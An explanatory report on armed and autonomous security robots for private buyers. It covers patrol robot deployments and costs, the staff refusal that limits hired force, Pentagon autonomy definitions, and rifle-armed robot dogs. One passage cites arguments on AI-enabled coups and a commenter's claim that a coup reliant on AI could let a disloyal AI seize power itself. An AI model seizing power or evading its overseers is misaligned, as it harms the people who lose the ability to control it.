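# Armed and autonomous security robots available to private buyers

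## What a private robotic guard force would consist of

A private robotic guard force is a group of machines that a company, institution or rich individual uses to watch a place and, if the machines are armed, to use force on people there. Its parts come from different fields. Security firms such as the American company Knightscope offer patrol robots, which are unarmed mobile machines that watch a site and alert people. Armies have fitted rifles to robot dogs, four-legged walking robots that civilian customers also buy. Other companies have put Tasers or pepper weapons on drones and turrets.

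A private buyer here means a person, company or other non-state body that buys for its own use. Such a buyer might gain coercive capacity, the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it. Rich people and companies have long been able to hire people to provide that capacity, but those people can refuse orders.

### Why hired force has limits

Staff refusal is the chance that hired people disobey, quit, leak or change sides. A guard told to beat a trespasser may refuse, or may do it and later tell the police, and an employer who expects either has a reason not to give the order. A bigger scheme needs more guards, any one of whom might talk. The guards also hold the weapons, so a dispute over pay can lead them to challenge the employer's control.

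The philosopher David Hume made the classic statement of this in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Hume divided that opinion into a sense of interest (the arrangement pays as well as any other the person could easily get) and a sense of right (the ruler is entitled to power, or the owner to his property). Both apply to a warehouse guard, who wants his wages and thinks the owner is entitled to keep strangers out. Neither makes guards humane. A well-paid guard who believes in his employer may carry out a cruel order without hesitation, so refusal is never certain, and money and conviction can make it less likely.

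Having human staff can still matter a great deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world avoided nuclear war only because people kept enough control over the weapons, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could permit the kind of disobedience this involved. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control. Similarly, the people who would benefit most from a private force having human staff are probably those outside the property it guards.

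Some rich men have worried about keeping control of their own guards. In *Survival of the Richest* (2018), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff described being paid to speak to five very wealthy men from the hedge-fund world at a private resort. One of them, the chief executive of a brokerage house who had nearly finished building an underground bunker, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" "The event" meant any collapse of the social order, whether from unrest, a virus or a nuclear explosion. They discussed his question for the rest of the hour.

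Rushkoff (2022), in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, added that one of the men had already arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on his signal, but wondered how he would pay them once even his cryptocurrency was worthless. In Hume's terms, the guards' interest would vanish with the money, and their sense of the owner's right might not last much longer. The men considered making the guards dependent, by locking the food supply with combinations only the men knew, or afraid, by putting them in disciplinary collars. They also considered building robots to replace the guards and serve as workers, if the technology could be developed in time. Rushkoff advised them to treat the guards very well now, but they were not persuaded.

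This is one man's account of a conversation with people he does not name, and the details differ a little between the two tellings. In the later one, the men come from technology investing as well as hedge funds. The account is decent evidence that some people with the money to buy a robotic guard force have seen why they might want one, but not that any of them has tried to get one.

After Rushkoff's first article, JC Cole, a farmer and former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, wrote to him to agree that wealthy people in bunkers would have trouble with their security teams. Cole was developing farms near New York as refuges for paying investors, with armed guards. He worried less about gangs with guns than about a woman at the end of the driveway, holding a baby and asking for food. A hired guard might open the gate for her, but a machine would do whatever its owner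 had decided beforehand, and the owner might not be able to see her.

### The argument from automated armies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who wants to seize power in a state needs the cooperation of many people, chiefly soldiers and officials, who can withhold it. If AI systems loyal to one leader can do the soldiers' and officials' work, that leader no longer has to win them over, and a very small group could do what used to take a faction of the army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on their work, applies the same reasoning to dictators already in power, who could build a police force and an army of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty, and use them to put down uprisings. It adds that a non-state actor could perhaps build an automated military from scratch.

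Only that last claim bears on private buyers, and it is speculative. The argument concerns AI and robots that can do *all* of soldiers' work, which is far more than watching a fence. A private buyer may need far less, since a coup has to overcome or win over a national army, while a warehouse owner has to deal with a few trespassers. The owner is also still subject to police and courts, which a successful coup leader does not have to worry about. So the argument doesn't apply directly to private buyers, and a small force could be technically easy to set up but of little use to its owner.

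Machines may not solve the loyalty problem at all. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that a person who attempts such a coup must trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time, so the attempt would make it much easier for a disloyal AI to take power for itself. Today's guard robots do not seek power, but a milder version of the problem applies to them. An owner who replaces human guards with robots still depends on the software and on whoever wrote it and can change it.

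### A trespasser at the fence

How much staff refusal remains depends on which tasks the machine leaves to people. Suppose a man climbs a warehouse fence at night. A human guard walks over, sees whether he is a burglar or a drunk teenager, and decides what to do. A patrol robot detects him on camera and alerts a control room, but somebody still has to come. The robot's coercive capacity comes mostly from whoever answers the alert.

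An armed guard robot might carry a less-lethal weapon, such as a Taser or pepper gel, which is meant to stop a person without killing but sometimes kills. That could be enough against one man at a fence, but it would probably not hold off an armed gang.

The simplest way to run such a machine is teleoperation, in which a person controls it from a distance. An operator, perhaps in another city, drives the robot to the fence, looks at a trespasser through its camera, aims and fires. Restraint may be easier for the operator because the trespasser can't hurt him, but being further from the consequences may also make it harder. He can still refuse, quit or leak what he saw.

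Under human authorisation, the software finds and follows a person and may aim at them, but a human operator must approve each use of force. Nobody has to drive the robot or watch empty footage, so one operator can cover many fences and the owner needs fewer people, though each operator can still prevent the use of force by not approving it.

Autonomous engagement means that the machine selects a target and uses force on it without a person approving that use. Someone may still be watching, with a button that stops the machine. This resembles human authorisation on paper, and people in the field often confuse the two, but an operator who does nothing because he is asleep, distracted or unwilling to be involved now lets the weapon fire instead of preventing it from firing. He may have only seconds to stop it.

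Suppose instead that the owner gives a standing order to spray anyone who comes over the fence after dark. Although the owner chose the rule, a machine acting on it is engaging targets autonomously under the definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive classifies a weapon system as semi-autonomous only if it engages individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a system may track targets, rank them and time the shot. But a general class of targets does not count as a specific group, and "anyone over the fence" is a general class that includes both a burglar and a cleaner who left her keys inside.

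The directive applies to the Pentagon, not to private buyers, so it is useful here mainly for its definitions. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so a robot that autonomously uses pepper spray falls under the same definition as one that shoots. It excludes unarmed platforms. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend installations against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, but only when their targets are *materiel*, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles. A US base that wanted a machine to select and spray human intruders by itself would therefore need a weapon that had passed the senior review, or a waiver for urgent military need.

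These categories depend at least as much on how the owner uses a machine as on how it was built. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), gives the example of the defence company Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The operator is involved because of policy and procedure. Tan also reports that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and argues that the update should tighten the definitions because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. A robot sold to a private buyer with human authorisation might likewise be able to work without it. Whether the buyer could make that change would depend on the software and who controls it.

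### What the buyer would have to obtain

A force that can coerce people without staff who might refuse, leak or defect would need five things.

A private robotic guard force needs a machine that works on its site. A robot that performs well on a smooth floor may get stuck on gravel or a kerb. One that guards a fence has to tell a person from a fox in the rain, every night, and get back to its charger. A fixed turret doesn't have to move around, but it covers only what it can see. Cole's plan for protecting a property used layers of fencing, warning signs, dogs and cameras to discourage people before anyone had to fight them. A robot's job is easier if it adds to such a system instead of replacing it.

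A private robotic guard force needs a weapon that its robots can carry, aim and fire without falling over or hitting the wrong person. For a gun, this usually means a remote weapon station, a powered mount with cameras that an operator aims and fires from a distance. The weapon also deters people even when it isn't fired, since most people will back away from a machine they believe can hurt them but may ignore one they know is harmless.

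The buyer also needs a way to decide on force without involving many people. Even without autonomous engagement, an owner could approve every use of force himself, or leave it to a brother he trusts, so that staff would have almost no opportunity to block the decision. But the owner has to sleep, and he can't watch ten fences at once during a riot. The robots also need people to reload their weapons, replace their batteries and repair their broken legs, and a technician who quits can disable them about as effectively as a guard who refuses to shoot can disable a human force.

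The force would also need legal permission or, failing that, impunity. Permission would have to cover owning the weapon, mounting it on a robot and using it on a person who may have done nothing worse than trespass. Impunity means breaking those rules without being punished, because nobody finds out, the authorities choose not to act, or there are no authorities left. Robots may not help much with keeping violations secret, since video recorded all night can be better evidence than the testimony of a guard with a reason to keep quiet.

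Finally, the buyer needs control of the robots that no outsider can take away. A maker might be able to switch off a robot remotely, or refuse to supply software and parts. An intruder in the network could turn the robots against the buyer, possibly all at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyber-attack, unlike other kinds of attack, can transfer a military's power to the attacker as well as disable it.

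The last two requirements conflict. After a collapse, Rushkoff's bunker owner would have little to fear from the courts, but the maker's servers and repair staff might be gone too. Rushkoff made a similar point about private islands, where water filters and solar panels need regular servicing and the owners depend on deliveries by air and sea. In normal times, a warehouse owner can get a new battery by courier, but he can also expect the police to get involved if his robot injures someone. A buyer preparing for a collapse would have to stock parts and obtain software that runs without its maker's support while the law still applied to him.

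## Patrol robots on the market and how they have performed

The machine is easier for a private buyer to get than the other four things a robotic guard force needs. Banks, warehouses, stadiums and data centres already have robots that walk or roll around their grounds, often under contracts that also cover software, repairs and people to watch the video. These robots are unarmed, so the owner still needs people to act on what the cameras show.

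### One patrol from start to finish

*Prioritizing Patrols*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes how Citizens Bank patrols its 120-acre campus in Johnston, Rhode Island. The campus has offices, car parks, and sports fields that the public can use. A robot dog called the DroneDog walks a programmed route, looking for open doors, people who seem to be loitering or hiding, and vehicles left running. When it returns to its shelter to recharge, a pilot launches a drone to take over, and the two machines together patrol for about 16 hours a day. If either detects something unusual, it alerts an analyst at Asylon Robotics, the company near Philadelphia that runs the service. The analyst phones the bank's control room, and the bank's security staff decide whether to send an officer or call the police.

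So an analyst, someone in the control room and an officer all have to do their jobs before anyone confronts a trespasser, and they don't all work for the bank.

Knightscope's robots are meant to work in a similar way. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* describes a patrol system that students there are developing with the company. An officer picks points on a map, and the software plots a path through them along lanes where the robot is allowed. About once a minute, the system checks the cameras for a person who is lying down, loitering or trespassing. If it flags someone, it sends the robot there and shows the officer live video. The officer can confirm the emergency and call the police while the robot stays and films, or dismiss a false alarm, such as people playing frisbee. Either way, the robot doesn't resume its patrol until the officer clicks a button, so the patrol can stall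 if the officer has left the desk.

A patrol robot's route has to suit the machine. Knightscope's K5 can't climb stairs, and in 2017 one of the company's robots ended up in a fountain in Washington, D.C. Citizens Bank replaced an earlier wheeled robot with a robot dog, partly because the wheeled one could cover so little of the terrain. The robot dog can handle that terrain and has now walked more than 14,000 miles, but Boston Dynamics, which makes the underlying machine, had to redesign the legs because they were cracking. Asylon says the outer structure has not broken on any of its robots since the redesign.

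Weather limits what the machines can see and when they can operate. The bank's previous supplier struggled with snow, wind and rain. The bank's current drone can fly for about 30 minutes at a time in winds of up to 25 miles an hour, so the bank has to rely on the dog when the wind is stronger.

Detection problems are harder to fix with better hardware. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, as saying that AI decision systems work well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" in situations outside their training data. Guards meet many such situations in a night. Someone lying in a car park may be drunk, injured, asleep or fixing a car, and the software is mainly meant to detect the person so that someone else can judge the situation.

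Even a correct alert only helps if someone responds. On 24 December 2023, a DroneDog at a utility yard in California walked round a container and found a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the fence. According to ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out*, she yelled at the robot, threw rocks at it, tried to push it over and chased it, then tried to steal spools of copper cable. The robot stayed upright and kept filming. An operator watching the video alerted on-site guards, and she fled without the cable as they began to respond. Asylon estimates that this saved its client $10,000 to $20,000.

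The robot succeeded here, but the incident is also fairly good evidence that it had almost no power to coerce anyone. The woman didn't leave when she saw it. It could not have held her, hurt her or blocked the hole in the fence, and Boston Dynamics' licence forbids customers from arming it, so any force would have come from the guards.

Remote monitoring also brings in outsiders who could leak information. At Citizens Bank, the first person to see an incident is an Asylon employee, whom the bank did not hire and cannot fire. An owner who wanted to have trespassers beaten up in secret would create a recording and a witness in another state. *What the Watchbot Sees*, an older account of police use of Knightscope's robots, reported that the robot kept its data for two weeks, during which the police could view or download it. A private buyer might negotiate different terms.

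### The robots and their customers

The K5 is the best known of these machines. It is about as tall as a person, weighs roughly 400 pounds and rolls at up to 3 miles an hour on flat ground. It has four video cameras and a button that connects passers-by to a human. According to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*, police, hospitals, warehouses and malls have used it.

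Its successor, the K7, is a four-wheeled robot for outdoor sites. It has been slow to reach the market. In August, Knightscope (2026) said it was moving into its second prototype phase and that the first deployments would begin in the last quarter of the year.

Spot, the Boston Dynamics robot dog, is a general-purpose machine that can climb stairs, cross uneven ground and carry about 30 pounds of equipment. Fortune (2026) reported a sharp rise in interest from data centres, and the US immigration agency ICE has bought Spot. Asylon adds cameras, thermal imaging and a processor to Spot to make the DroneDog, which it supplies along with drones and round-the-clock monitoring. Asylon's customers include the logistics company GXO and the Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta.

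Daxbot, from an Oregon company of the same name, has been used to record number plates, photograph parking violations and tell trespassers to leave. The company is now moving into surveying pavements for disabled access, with contracts in at least nine US cities since September 2025.

| Robot | Task | Customers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightscope K5 | Rolls around flat sites, films, connects callers | Malls, hospitals, warehouses, city and transit police | $9 an hour in New York; $21,000 a year offered in San Antonio; about $64,000 a year in Dublin, Ohio |
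| Knightscope K7 | Outdoor patrol on four wheels | First deployments due in late 2026 | None yet |
| Spot, as Asylon's DroneDog | Walks fence lines and stairs, often paired with a drone | Warehouses, a bank, a stadium, military bases | About $131,000 a year per system in the Securitas deal, monitoring included |
| Daxbot | Patrols car parks and campuses | Salem, Oregon; a campus in Tempe, Arizona | None reported |

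Koetsier (2026), in *Biggest robot security deal ever?*, interviewed Asylon's chief executive, Damon Henry, about the company's deal with Securitas, one of the world's largest guard companies. Henry said the deal was worth $17 million over five years and covered robot dogs and drones at critical infrastructure sites. The interview appeared on 22 October 2026, but neither company seems to have published the signing date. The terms rely on Henry's account, since Asylon's news page did not list the deal in late November and Securitas does not appear to have announced it.

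Accounts of the deal's scope also differ slightly. Henry spoke of "some of their critical infrastructure customers", while Koetsier (2026), in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*, reports that 26 systems are going to a single US organisation. If 26 is right, each system costs about $131,000 a year, which covers the machine and the people who monitor and maintain it.

The deal may well be the largest of its kind, as Henry and Koetsier both suggest, but it is small for the guard industry. Asylon had just over 50 robots deployed across the US at the time of the interview, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put its workforce at 100. That is about two employees per robot, but many of them build hardware or write software, so the ratio doesn't show how many people are needed to run patrols.

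### How the contracts have gone

The non-profit newsroom Proof News made the best attempt to count successes and failures, and published its findings with 404 Media in August 2026. Its reporters searched news articles and contacted the contract holders. They found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

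This count is probably not a good estimate of how often patrol robots fail. Knightscope reports 434 clients, though some may have only its emergency phones, and Asylon's robots are at dozens of private sites that never make the news. A search of news articles tends to find city governments, which have to disclose their spending, and embarrassing incidents involving robots. It can easily miss a warehouse that renews its contract every year or cancels it without publicity. Some of the 13 were also short trials that ended as planned. The count is good evidence that many public trials did not lead to lasting use, but weak evidence about private sites.

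The advertised price of a security robot can be misleading, as a trial in New York showed. In 2023 the police leased a K5 for the Times Square subway station at a reported $9 an hour. Eric Adams, then mayor, noted that this was below the minimum wage and that the robot took no bathroom or meal breaks. However, an officer regularly accompanied it, partly to stop people vandalising it. The robot was supposed to patrol from midnight to 6 a.m., but a security officer at the station said he rarely saw it away from its charger. The trial cost $12,250, not counting the officer's time, and the robot ended up in an empty shopfront. Popular Science found no clear sign that it had affected crime.

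San Antonio's airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024, with an option to lease it for a year at $21,000. The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and it did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. The airport turned down the lease.

Dublin, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, gave its K5 a longer trial. The robot, nicknamed DubBot, began patrolling a parking garage on 25 July 2025, and the city ended the programme on 12 May 2026. In that time, it identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). The city had paid $128,080 to use two robots for a year but never deployed the second. It expects $60,532 back, which leaves a cost of $67,548.

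The second robot was meant for a park. City spokeswoman Robyn Gray said the park lacked the infrastructure to support it and that Knightscope needed more time to build it, according to Guessing Headlights' *$67,548 Dublin Police Robot Sacked From Service*, which draws on the Columbus Dispatch.

Dexerto's *AI-powered “robo cops” are now patrolling Ohio* reported when the programme began that DubBot worked 12-hour shifts. If it worked one shift every day, it patrolled for about 3,500 hours at a net cost of about $19 an hour, almost exactly what an average American security guard earns.

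The city of Salem, Oregon, put three Daxbots in a downtown parking garage for three months to deter trespassing. The robots sent number plates and photographs to the police. The trial ended in April 2026, and a spokesperson said there was no further funding for robot security. Complaints about the garage have been "drastically down" since then, but the police don't know whether this is due to a lingering effect of the Daxbots or to new traffic-calming devices.

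Some private customers have renewed their contracts or ordered more robots. Citizens Bank recently renewed with Asylon for three years. SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD Builds ROAMEO Presence With Third Order From Logistics Client* (2026) reports that a global logistics company has ordered a third patrol vehicle from RAD, a competitor of Knightscope, to protect a cosmetics manufacturer. Suppliers are happy to publicise such cases, but it is plausible that robots do better at private compounds than in public places, because compounds are easier to guard. A fenced yard at night has few people in it and most of them shouldn't be there, so an alert is usually worth investigating, whereas nearly everyone a robot sees in a subway station or public garage has a right to be there.

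### A robot company buys human guards

Knightscope now supplies human guards as well as robots. On 27 February 2026, it completed its purchase of Event Risk, a guard company with more than 400 staff that now operates as the Knightscope Security Force. Quartr's *Knightscope (KSCP) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives the price as $18 million. In a July press release, Knightscope (2026) described its offering as a combination of autonomous machines, software and "licensed armed and unarmed security agents". A customer can therefore get robots and armed guards under one contract, and the guards carry the weapons.

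Knightscope's accounts help explain the decision. Knightscope (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $11.3 million, up 5%, and a net loss of $33.8 million. Its products and services cost $4.8 million more to provide than customers paid for them, even before research and administration. After the purchase, revenue rose to $6.0 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $9.0 million in the second, which was 228% more than a year earlier. Knightscope attributes the second-quarter increase to the guards. If its older business had stayed about level, the guards would account for roughly two-thirds of that quarter's revenue, so they probably now bring in more revenue than its machines.

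*Force For Good* (Li, 2026), a shareholder letter from Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, gives a fairer measure of first-quarter growth. Reported revenue rose 106%, but the increase was 39% after adjusting for the purchase. That is respectable, though the company still loses a lot of money. It lost $14.1 million in the second quarter and, by Quartr's figures, $11.8 million in the third, on third-quarter revenue of $8.7 million. According to the third-quarter summary, manufacturing of the K7 has begun.

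404 Media's article also wrongly describes Knightscope as "$273 million in debt". At the end of 2025, the company had about $4 million in debt and about $13 million in total liabilities, according to the balance sheet that edgar.tools compiles from its filings. Its accumulated deficit, the sum of its past losses, was about $227 million, but most of that money came from shareholders, whom it doesn't have to repay. Barchart reports a loss of $10.3 million for the first quarter of 2026, which would bring the deficit to about $237 million by the end of March. The article's $273 million is probably this figure with two digits swapped.

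Knightscope's shortage of cash is a more urgent problem than its debt. Its cash fell from $20.6 million at the start of 2026 to $8.2 million by the end of June. Its auditor has substantial doubt about whether it can continue as a going concern, meaning that it may run out of money, according to a company filing reproduced by Equibles. Customers who lease a K5 rely on Knightscope for software, monitoring and repairs, and could lose all three if it went bankrupt. This risk is lower with larger suppliers such as Boston Dynamics, which the carmaker Hyundai controls. A recent US ban on new foreign-made robots may help American suppliers by removing some of their competitors.

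### What a robot saves

Staffing a guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time guard works about 2,080 hours a year, so the post needs about 4.2 guards, or more to cover holidays and sickness. Private guards in the US earn about $40,000 a year on average, so pay for the post is about $168,000 a year.

According to Gray, Dublin originally planned to spend $238,440 on two robots over two years, or about $119,000 a year. Two robots on 12-hour shifts would cover the whole post and save $49,000 a year, or 29%. The saving is nearly two-thirds if only one robot is counted, at about $60,000 a year, but one robot would cover only half of the post's hours.

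The robots still need people to monitor them and respond to alerts. If one remote monitor on a guard's pay watches ten of these posts at once, monitoring adds about $17,000 a year per post and leaves a saving of $32,000. If the owner also has to keep a guard on site at all hours to answer alerts, the total rises to about $305,000, or 80% more than the original cost of the guards. A small site that wants its own responder is therefore better off with just the guards. A site that relies on the police can save money, but it has to wait for them and can't tell them what to do.

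Robots do better on big sites. A site with three round-the-clock posts needs about 12.6 guards, who together cost $505,000 a year. If the owner replaces two of the posts with robots and keeps guards at the third to respond, the annual cost falls to about $441,000. That saves only 13% but cuts the number of guards to just over four.

A guard costs an employer more than wages, because the employer also covers taxes, insurance and often a guard company's profit. The Carnegie Mellon summary, which repeats Knightscope's sales case, uses $25 to $65 an hour for guards and $1 to $11 for robots. With guards at $25 an hour and the same robot prices, the three-post site would save about 24%.

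Asylon's *Robotic Security, Simplified* quotes a customer who reports saving $90,000 per robot per year, which looks fairly plausible. Staffing a post around the clock at $25 an hour costs $219,000 a year, about $88,000 more than a system under the Securitas deal. But to save that much, the robot would have to replace the whole post, and Citizens Bank's dog and drone together patrol only 16 hours a day.

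Many customers don't intend to dismiss any guards. Brent McLaughlin, Asylon's chief operations officer, says the company's largest customer needs about a million guard hours and can fill only about three-quarters of them. He says such customers want to "backfill" missing guards. By his account, the robots do work that nobody was doing, and the number of guards stays the same.

A rich owner who worries about disloyal guards may care less about saving 13% or 24% than about going from 13 guards to four. But the robots have replaced the guards who patrolled and watched. The remaining four are the ones who confront trespassers, and each has more power to refuse orders because there are fewer colleagues to take over.

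### Deterrence and security theatre

Suppliers argue that patrol robots deter crime by being visible, so a site may never need guards to respond to an incident. Derek Lemire, who manages physical security systems at Citizens Bank, says people who notice the robot's flashing lights know someone is recording them. He reports no car break-ins or catalytic converter thefts on the bank's campus in almost seven years.

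The suppliers also have figures. Knightscope's *It's All About the Results!* (2026) advertises a 46% fall in crime reports at one client, from 48 to 26. Koetsier reports that crime indices fell by 13% for Asylon's high-end logistics customers.

None of this evidence is strong. Lemire's seven years began before the bank met Asylon in 2022, and they include an earlier supplier's machines and the bank's own guards. Suppliers chose to publish the other figures and gave no comparison with similar sites that had no robot. Companies are also most likely to order a robot after an unusually bad few months, when crime would often fall anyway. Complaints can fall without a robot, as they did sharply in Salem after the robots had gone.

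Critics call the robots security theatre, meaning that they make people feel safer without making them safer. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called the subway K5 a "trash can on wheels". Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that the robots are "more optics than results". He accepts that visible cameras can sometimes deter crime without the cost of a salary, but sees no clear evidence that robots prevent or solve crimes better than people do.

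DubBot's record of no arrests, which critics like to cite, is also weak evidence, because it fits both a useless robot and one that deterred every thief in the garage. To tell which, Dublin would have needed to compare crime in the garage with crime in earlier years or in similar garages, and the results it gave reporters contain no such comparison. The critics are probably right that suppliers have not shown much effect, but that does not prove the robots have none.

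Even if a robot is only for show, it may still make some people leave. In 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, used a Knightscope robot to patrol outside its office, according to a widely read report, to deter nearby homeless encampments. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) reports that the shelter then received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against it, and stopped using the robot. The pressure to stop came from strangers, and no guard had to refuse an order. That pressure worked because the robot was in public view and the shelter cared about its reputation, neither of which would apply to a remote private compound.

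Robots also deter people less when people test them. On the campus in Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot told Adam Pioth to leave the premises, and his video of an onlooker outwitting the robot eventually appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Pioth went back often, and he said that after a while the robots no longer shouted at him for trespassing but stopped, looked at him and rolled slowly on. The robots were gone from the campus by March 2026.

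## Rifles and other weapons on ground robots

The robots in Tempe had no way to hurt Adam Pioth, so he could safely ignore them, but he couldn't safely ignore an armed robot. Since 2021, several companies have shown robot dogs that carry rifles, shotguns or grenade launchers, nearly all of them for armed forces. The main exception is a robot dog with a flamethrower, which people in most US states can order online.

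### What a remote weapon station does

Armed forces have long used remote weapon stations on vehicles and ships so that the gunner can stay under cover. On a robot, the gunner may be much further away but does the same job. Cameras, usually including a thermal one for darkness, send the operator a picture. The operator can follow a target with a hand controller, or software can keep the camera on it. Motors then aim the gun, which is harder than pointing the camera because a bullet drops in flight and a walking person will have moved by the time it arrives. Someone then has to authorise the shot, and an electrical signal fires the gun.

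Software is good at tracking a target and aiming, which need speed and steadiness. Authorising a shot takes judgement about who the person is and whether to shoot. Under human authorisation, the operator supplies only that judgement, so a weapon station with good tracking software may be technically close to firing by itself.

The operator also has to do remotely what a soldier would do by hand. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Robotic Rifle*, the American weapons company SWORD says the operator of its rifle module for robot dogs can load the first round, fire, clear the chamber and make the gun safe from a distance.

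### Why a robot dog makes a poor gun mount

A robot dog is a less stable platform for a rifle than an armoured vehicle, which weighs many tonnes and barely moves when a rifle-calibre gun fires from its roof. The robot stands on four thin legs and may weigh less than the person it is aiming at. If its body tilts by one degree, the shot lands about 1.75 metres off at a range of 100 metres. With an automatic weapon, the recoil from each shot also disturbs the aim of the next.

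The most informative public test of a gun on a robot dog comes from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has close ties to the Chinese military. *Mechanical characteristics and firing disturbances of quadruped combat platforms* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examines how firing shakes such a robot. According to *China's robotic dog can shoot like a pro* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from the South China Morning Post), the team fixed a machine gun to a robot dog with a shock-absorbing mount and fired ten-round bursts at a human-sized target 100 metres away. About half the shots landed within 5 cm of the centre. The equivalent figure for an M16 rifle is 12 cm, which skilled shooters can halve.

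The newspaper concluded that most bullets aimed at a person's chest would hit the region of the heart. This slightly overstates the result, because the measure covers only the best five shots in ten, and the other five may have landed much further out. The result is still good evidence that recoil doesn't rule out accurate fire from a stationary robot dog. The researchers had not yet validated the robot's accuracy while it walked. They also thought the American military was wrong to strap weapons straight onto its robots, as it often seemed to do.

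They also wanted to carry more than 100 rounds. At the gun's rate of 750 rounds a minute, 100 rounds last eight seconds. A guard would fire far fewer rounds, but smaller robots have much tighter limits on weight and battery life. The Go1, a consumer robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, can carry about 8 pounds and has about an hour of battery life, according to the magazine Coffee or Die. A weapon of that weight would leave no capacity for a better camera or a second battery.

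The radio link causes different problems. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security weaknesses, notes that a delay of 50 milliseconds, which would hardly matter to a wheeled robot, can make a legged one miss a step on the stairs and fall. It adds that legged robots are more mentally demanding to drive. Robots that balance themselves should suffer less from delay, but aiming still depends on a current picture. If the video is half a second old, a person walking at normal speed is about 70 cm from where the operator sees them.

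An intruder who jams the signal also stops the robot from firing if it needs an operator's approval. The owner could avoid this by letting the software fire without approval, so a bad radio link is one reason to choose autonomous engagement even if the owner trusts the operators.

### From a trade-show rifle to special forces

The first prominent American example was SPUR, the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle, which SWORD and the robot maker Ghost Robotics showed at an army trade convention in Washington in October 2021. It put a rifle on the back of Ghost's Vision 60 robot dog. TWZ's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs (Updated)* speculated that SPUR might one day lock on to targets by itself, but Ghost replied that a remote operator fully controlled the weapon.

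SPUR has a claimed range of 1,200 metres. The figure appeared at the show on a product card that Ghost told TWZ it had not supplied, and SWORD's own description gives the same number. If the spread in the Nanjing test grew only in proportion to distance, half the shots at 1,200 metres would land inside a circle about 120 cm wide, more than twice the width of a person's chest. A precision rifle firing single shots should do better than a machine gun firing bursts, so SWORD's claim could be true, but neither company appears to have published a test at that distance.

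A guard robot wouldn't need a range of 1,200 metres, because most fences are tens of metres from whatever they protect. A bullet that can hit a target at that distance can also hit someone on a neighbouring property.

The US Army took up the idea next. In *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry*, Roaten (2023) reported that the Army was considering putting its new infantry rifle on the Vision 60 and had already tried an older carbine. Q-UGV, short for quadrupedal unmanned ground vehicle, is the military's name for a robot dog. The Army wanted a "battle buddy" for foot soldiers that was cheap enough to lose in places where it would rather not risk a person.

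In May 2024, a salesman for Onyx Industries said that Marine special operators had two Vision 60s armed with SENTRY, the company's remote weapon station (Altman and Parken, 2024, *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators (Updated)*). SENTRY's software scans for people, vehicles and drones, locks on to them and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. The salesman called SENTRY an autonomous weapon system, but under the Pentagon definitions it would be semi-autonomous if the operator really selects each target.

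He also said that the Marines were using the robots in tunnels and for perimeter security, and that Dyess Air Force Base in Texas was experimenting with others to guard its perimeter. Perimeter security is the military use closest to what a private buyer would want. He added that the operator could be anywhere in the world, so an owner could approve every shot himself without being on site.

The Marine command corrected him the next day. It said it was evaluating the robot dog as one of many ground robotics systems, with weapons as one possible load, and was "not fielding this capability at this time". It also warned that Onyx's comments might describe the company's products more accurately than the command's plans. The Marines did evaluate an armed robot dog, but the claim that they were putting it into use comes only from the man selling it.

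Later that year, the Army tried a robot dog with a different rifle turret, called Lone Wolf, which appeared among anti-drone weapons at Fort Drum, New York, according to TWZ's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*. In September, what appeared to be the same turret went to Saudi Arabia, where it fired at several static ground targets, according to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024). The Army didn't say how many it hit. A spokesman had earlier cautioned that such demonstrations do not necessarily lead to a programme or funding.

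In December 2025, Ghost Robotics' chief executive said in Roaten's *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV* that the US military still had no formal requirement for robot dogs. Without one, the armed forces can buy a few robots for trials but are unlikely to order them in large numbers.

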